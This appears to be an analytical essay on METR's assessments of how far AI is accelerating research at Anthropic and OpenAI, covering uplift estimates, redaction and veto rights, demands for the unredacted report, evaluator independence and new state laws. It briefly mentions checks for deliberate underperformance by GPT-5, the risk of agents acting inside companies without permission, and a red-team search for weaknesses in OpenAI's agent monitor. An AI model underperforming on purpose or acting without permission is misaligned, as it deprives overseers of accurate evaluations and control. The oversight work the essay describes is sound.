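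The estimate changes more if the new code isn't as good as the old. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which would lower the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer programs for the same job. If its code is 1.8 times as long, a rough figure from METR's trial in early 2025, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is 1.8 to 2.1. Any help outside coding would raise the estimate, and making other work 1.3 times faster would take it from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's final estimate was about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and he noted that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion.

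Kwa guessed that Anthropic would reach its threshold at an uplift of about 3.5, while Redwood Research's figure was 5.3. Both used a weight of 0.55, but the estimates differ because Kwa calculated the uplift needed to double research output, and Redwood Research calculated the uplift needed to double all progress, including the part that comes from training compute. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress, so 5.3 is the better comparison.

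The next table converts each estimate into overall progress, using Redwood Research's preferred weights throughout.

| Source of the estimate | Period | Researcher uplift | Implied pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's best guess | Spring 2026 | 1.55 times | 1.2 times |
| Kwa's central estimate | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's staff survey | Spring 2026 | 4 times | 1.75 times |
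| Cotra's estimate | October 2026 | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| Anthropic's Slack polls | October 2026 | 12 times | 2.9 times |

Cotra's figure gives more than a doubling here because it allows for diminishing returns and the table does not.

These conversions offer a rough test of METR's attribution. If Anthropic's pace was already 1.9 times its old rate in the spring, AI would have accounted for only about a fifth of the acceleration with an uplift of 1.55, and about half with an uplift of 2.5. For AI to account for 80% in October, the uplift would have had to be nearly four, before any allowance for diminishing returns. A rise from about two to nearly four in about half a year is fast, but Anthropic's researchers got considerably stronger models over the summer. METR's estimate is therefore believable even if one rejects the 12-fold answers from Slack. If the true uplift in October was still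 below 2.5, METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI.

### Whether Anthropic has met its threshold

Anthropic's threshold has several parts, and the evidence that the company has met them is better for some than for others. Cotra thought the company had already crossed the threshold, and the company said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but neither statement settles the question.

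AI has to be a plausible cause of a large part of the acceleration, and METR's estimate of 80% clearly meets that condition. AI remains a plausible cause even under nostalgebraist's alternative, since the company could have benefited from both reinforcement learning and AI agents. The trend must also look likely to lead to further acceleration. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

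The evidence is weakest on whether the pace of progress has doubled. METR's central estimate from AECI is a factor slightly below two, and its overall judgement is "around" two. METR also compares against the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which is easier to beat than the fastest earlier rate, the baseline in Anthropic's policy. If that fastest rate was 20% above the average, a factor of 1.9 on METR's baseline would be about 1.6 on Anthropic's.

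The wording gives Cotra's reading some support, since by Cotra's summary the condition covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. A company that believes it may imminently double its pace is close to expecting a doubling. But the public evidence shows only that Anthropic was near the threshold in October, and Cotra's "already" is more definite than METR's numbers. Because the threshold is only an early warning, waiting for a more precise measurement would gain little.

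Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures relevant to this calculation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026). He wrote that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years had come from algorithmic progress. He also wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

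Kaplan's account supports METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also lowers the uplift needed to double the pace of progress. If algorithms supplied 80% of past progress, they would have to improve 2.25 times as fast. With labour and compute weighted equally, that takes an uplift of about five instead of 6.3 to 9. However, Kaplan's account does not help to show that AI was responsible. If algorithms were already dominating progress before AI could do much of the research, rapid algorithmic progress is not by itself a sign of automation. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is a reason to give labour less weight, which would raise the required uplift.

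Kwa also worried that the threshold could miss a dangerous acceleration. It counts only the speed-up that comes from AI, but AI companies are also adding computing power for experiments very quickly. If a company had eight times as much computing power in two years, and AI had just reached the 3.5-fold uplift at which Kwa expects the threshold to apply, research would move about five times as fast as it would with today's computing power and no AI. That comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because part of the extra computing power would only make up for ideas becoming harder to find. But safety staff would have to keep up with the total pace, whatever caused it.

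### OpenAI's figures about its own research

Two weeks after METR's report, OpenAI published its own measurements in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). It estimated that its agents, when given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, completed 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

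Unlike METR's time-horizon results, these come from real research work, but they can't be compared with METR's factor of 1.9 because OpenAI measured how often agents finish a task, not how fast its models improve. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. If researchers learned between March and October which tasks their agents were good at and gave them more of those, the rate would have risen even if the agents hadn't improved. If researchers instead trusted better agents with harder work, the figures could understate the improvement.

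The figures also don't show whether OpenAI has reached its own thresholds. An agent that fails at half of its longer tasks might still be as useful as the mid-career assistant in the High level, at least to a researcher who can run dozens of them. A success rate of 46% is strong evidence against the superhuman research agent that would meet the Critical level, but the pace of progress at OpenAI would need a separate measurement.

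No outside evaluator has published a check of these numbers. Naam used them to argue that AI does far worse on real research than forecasts suggest, but had to take OpenAI's data as given. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on an exercise inside OpenAI, but they were looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. There are estimates of how fast Anthropic's models are improving and how much of that is due to AI, but METR has published neither for OpenAI.

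## Access, redaction and control over publication

METR could estimate how fast Anthropic's research was moving only because Anthropic gave it access to company records, and Anthropic then decided how much of that evidence readers would see. METR also made its other main assessments of automated research under private agreements. These agreements let the developer remove non-public information from an evaluator's report before publication (a redaction right), and some have also let it stop publication altogether (a veto right).

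### Six assessments compared

| Assessment | Time available | Models seen | Chain of thought | Internal data | Interviews | Payment | Redaction right | Veto right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Three weeks | The model before release | Yes | OpenAI's answers to a checklist | None reported | None | Yes | Yes |
| First review of Anthropic's automated R&D section, May 2026 | Seven weeks | None supplied for the review | None reported | Survey questions, an internal review, monitoring results | None reported, but METR could question staff on Slack | None | Yes, unused | Yes, unused |
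| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | One-month assessment window | Best internal models of four companies | Yes | How staff use and monitor AI, and trends in the pace of progress | None reported | None | Yes | No, but a company could withdraw silently |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Not reported | Two versions before release | Yes | Benchmark scores, incidents, questionnaire answers | None reported | None | Yes | Yes, over conclusions that depended on non-public information |
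| Second review of Anthropic's automated R&D section, November 2026 | Part of the eleven weeks below | None tested | None reported | Private version of the risk report, plus the data below | Those below | None | Yes | None reported |
| Pace of research at Anthropic, October 2026 | Eleven weeks | None tested, but METR saw scores for unreleased models | None reported | Training metrics, computing power, headcount, AI use | About fifteen | None | Yes, used on most of the key evidence | None reported |

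METR took no payment for any of the six assessments. The companies supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis in the October assessment, according to Bot Mutiny.

Each of the other limits weakened a particular conclusion. Lack of time mattered most when a model was too strong for METR's tests, and it was one reason METR's verdict on Claude Mythos 5 was tentative.

In the October assessment, METR relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores for the unreleased models, so its finding that progress had roughly doubled covers only well-specified tasks. If METR had given those models open-ended work, such as designing an evaluation, it might have learned whether their research judgement was improving as quickly.

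METR read GPT-5's chain of thought, but readers of its published report saw less of it. According to Sato, the redactions included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details about an interim report that METR sent to OpenAI on 1 August 2025. Sato says none of them affected METR's conclusions. But METR's main evidence that GPT-5 wasn't deliberately underperforming came from reading its reasoning, so the missing extracts make that finding harder for others to check.

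Anthropic surveyed 16 staff in February and sent follow-up messages to five of them. METR saw only summaries of those messages, and could have judged much better whether staff felt any pressure if it had interviewed them itself. METR did hold fifteen interviews in October, but could not determine from them how much AI had contributed, which is one reason to treat its estimate of 80% as a guess.

Brinsa reports that Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data during the October assessment. A refusal would most weaken a negative finding. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but any data Anthropic withheld might have revealed one.

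Readers can learn less from an evaluator's reassuring verdicts if developers can block its warnings. If an evaluator found eight models safe and two dangerous, and the developers blocked both warnings, the public would see only the eight reassuring reports. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol, as they had with GPT-5. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it says that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on anything else. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical threshold relied partly on scores from OpenAI, so OpenAI might have been able to block the opposite finding.

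Anthropic's veto over the first section review was less of a problem because Anthropic let METR say publicly from the start that the review was under way. If the review had never appeared, people would have asked why.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the clearest case of wider access changing what an evaluator could find. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models, with access to the raw chain of thought. They also told METR how their staff used and monitored AI, and how the pace of progress was changing. METR assessed the companies as they were between 16 February and 16 March 2026, whether or not they were about to release anything.

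That timing matters for automated research because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it to the public. METR had been making this argument since January 2025, when it published "AI models can be dangerous before public deployment".

METR found that AI agents were already doing significant engineering work at AI companies, and much of its evidence came from the companies. Test tasks could not have established this, because a high score would show only that agents could do the work, not that anyone was giving it to them.

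According to its summary, METR also measured what the agents could do, using four of its own benchmarks, two others, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The agents did best on tasks where progress is easy to check, such as optimising a program, finding security flaws or rebuilding existing software. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. Agents completed some programs that would take a person weeks.

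This is much longer than the 12-hour time horizon that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The type of task probably explains more of the gap than any secret advantage of the internal models does. An agent rebuilding a program can keep comparing its version with the original and detect each mistake immediately. Few research projects allow this kind of check.

The agents were significantly weaker at tasks that required them to use strategic judgement, act stealthily or predict what an adversary would do. Of these, strategic judgement matters most for automating research. Agents like these could still speed up research without fully automating it. Eleven days earlier, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility.

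METR believes the depth of its access also affected its main verdict, about agents operating inside a company without permission. It could put an upper limit on that risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR thinks repeated assessments of whole companies are much more promising than examining each model on release, at least for risks from misalignment.

The companies had some control over what METR published, but not over the final text. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report from those. One week before publication, METR sent all four companies a draft to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made small changes for accuracy.

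METR also disclosed several weaknesses in this arrangement, including that any company could withdraw without the public being told, until it approved the use of its information. METR's website lists Amazon as a partner in piloting risk assessments, but Amazon isn't one of the four companies in the report. It may have taken part in a different exercise. But the published report wouldn't show whether a fifth company had left this one after seeing an unflattering draft.

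Companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR told readers about this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and did not mention the redaction of some interesting supporting details. It acknowledged that deciding which redactions to mention was subjective.

METR wrote that its need to stay on good terms with the companies affected its decision to offer a silent exit and gave it "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

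Any careful author would leave out weak claims. Avoiding comparisons takes more away from readers on this subject, because each developer's threshold concerns its own models and its own pace of research. A reader of the public report can't tell which of the four developers had gone furthest in automating its research, or compare the findings with any one company's threshold.

A comment under METR's post reads, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This fairly describes a voluntary pilot, but it may become less true as companies publicly promise to accept outside assessment, because an evaluator who walked away would then embarrass them.

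### From veto to redaction

In its first section review, published on 8 May 2026, METR said that Anthropic had a general veto because the two were still piloting the process. METR intended future agreements to cover only redactions, with no such veto. Eleven days later, it published the Frontier Risk Report, over which no company had a right of approval.

OpenAI has since taken part in the Frontier Risk Report without a right to approve it, but in June METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol still needed OpenAI's approval.

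The terms changed faster with Anthropic. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face.

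Anthropic said the plan was meant to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. It argued that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see it on the public's behalf and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The plan relies on the public trusting the evaluator instead of the company, and its success depends on how well the evaluator can explain its conclusions.

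METR had set out its own principles the day before. Under them, as METR describes their use in the October assessment, a company may redact any non-public information. METR may then tell readers whether the company did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR had promised only to mention redactions it considered highly relevant.

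METR's second section review soon tested the new terms. METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the July models might have crossed the threshold, and it published that disagreement. This is good evidence that METR can publish unwelcome conclusions under this arrangement. METR could share its main conclusions freely this time, but a right to remove "any non-public information" is broad. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before was non-public until METR published it, so a less willing company might have read the terms strictly and tried to remove it.

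### What Anthropic removed in November

Anthropic made no redactions in the spring, when it had a veto, but in the autumn, when it had only a right to redact, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The spring review dealt largely with a staff survey, whose flaws METR could discuss without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. The October assessment covered training metrics and forecasts for a future model, so Anthropic had much more information to protect.

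METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and says it noted every redaction that mattered to its conclusions either there or in the text. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private. Readers therefore know roughly which parts of the argument are missing, including the analysis of bottlenecks and the reasons for thinking AI caused most of the acceleration.

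Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential material that might speed up its competitors. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

There is a safety reason for withholding this information as well as a commercial one. If Anthropic has found methods that double the speed of research, publishing them would help every other developer speed up too, and the thresholds exist because faster research is dangerous. An evaluator concerned about acceleration should therefore not want its report to spread those methods.

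But the argument is much stronger for methods than for results. A rival could use a description of how Anthropic automated part of its training, but would gain far less from learning how confident METR was that AI, rather than hiring, had caused the acceleration. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted text covered methods and how much covered results. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had commercial reasons to guard its methods regardless of their effect on safety.

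METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and complained, in words Brinsa quotes, that readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". That reliance is particularly uncomfortable here because METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. A trusted reader's summary might have been enough if the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion, but the public needs more than one expert to see evidence that experts could reasonably interpret differently.

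Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, had made a general version of this argument in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra thought it was premature to talk about outsiders "auditing" safety and "verifying" promises, as people were already doing, because companies do not make standardised claims about loss-of-control risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra concluded that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to depend on private judgement. The same argument applies to the pace of research, where METR's estimate also depended heavily on its assumptions.

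The material a company withholds can also be less reassuring than what it publishes. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the internal version of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the section on automated research, Anthropic also expressed less certainty in the internal version than in the public one that it was below its threshold. Two sections of one report are limited evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that redactions are neutral.

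### Requests for the full report

Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White, on 27 November 2026. He asked for the complete report by 4 December or, failing that, an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

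Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave this as a general reason and did not explain the redactions individually. White conceded in the letter, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

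Byrne (2026) replied within hours, in a letter of the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee whose job is to scrutinise AI. White's reason also reinforced the committee's concern that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

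Byrne's narrower request is hard to answer with Anthropic's stated reason, because other developers would learn nothing from a document that stayed confidential. Anthropic could reply that every copy adds to the risk of a leak, and even specialists in this field are targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A committee could reduce the risk by reading the report on Anthropic's premises or by appointing a technical adviser to read it.

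The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz endorsed the idea and suggested that Congress should want to see the full report and whatever else Anthropic and Amodei know. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought they were worth accepting to get the investigation.

A subpoena would have legal force, which Byrne does not claim for the letters. But Anthropic invited this investigation, and other developers might be less willing to give METR access if they expected lawmakers to demand whatever it wrote down. This drawback would largely disappear if the law required developers to give evaluators access.

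Anthropic could also let a second evaluator check METR's reasoning without showing anything to politicians or rivals. It already works with other evaluators, and one with suitable expertise and the same access as METR could say whether it agreed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. The public still would not see the evidence, but a second opinion would show whether the 80% figure depends on one team's interpretation.

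### How independent METR is

The more evidence a company removes, the more METR's independence matters. METR is reasonably independent financially. It takes no money from AI companies and does not accept gifts made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need a developer's money. But it uses large amounts of free tokens from the companies, for engineering and research as well as for evaluations.

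The UK's AI Security Institute is one of METR's donors and has used METR's tasks in its own tests. Any agreement between the two is therefore agreement between connected organisations, though this connection is not a conflict of interest involving any AI company.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. The essay's best evidence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard.

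Social ties are harder to regulate than money, and METR's refusal of donations does not address them. But the essay appeared in September, before METR's November publications. METR has since contradicted Anthropic's public claim to be below its threshold, and it had already found the company's February argument inadequate. A captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do either. METR's own account of the Frontier Risk Report suggests that friendly relations have a milder effect, influencing which redactions it contests and which minor criticisms it publishes.

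Gyges also objects that METR has far too few people for the job Amodei described. Amodei had proposed that embedded evaluators check whether a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models, and had compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. METR's October assessment took roughly half a year of one person's work, mainly on one question.

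The comparison with banks also fails because METR lacks authority, as Gyges points out. Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. This is a more serious weakness than friendships or shared offices. Anthropic wrote in October that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR can test public models without anyone's permission and has agreements with several companies, so it would survive a dispute with Anthropic, but it could not repeat its October assessment without Anthropic's cooperation.

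### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act doesn't require one either. From 1 January 2027, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

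Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will by then be about fifteen times as long as in November 2026.
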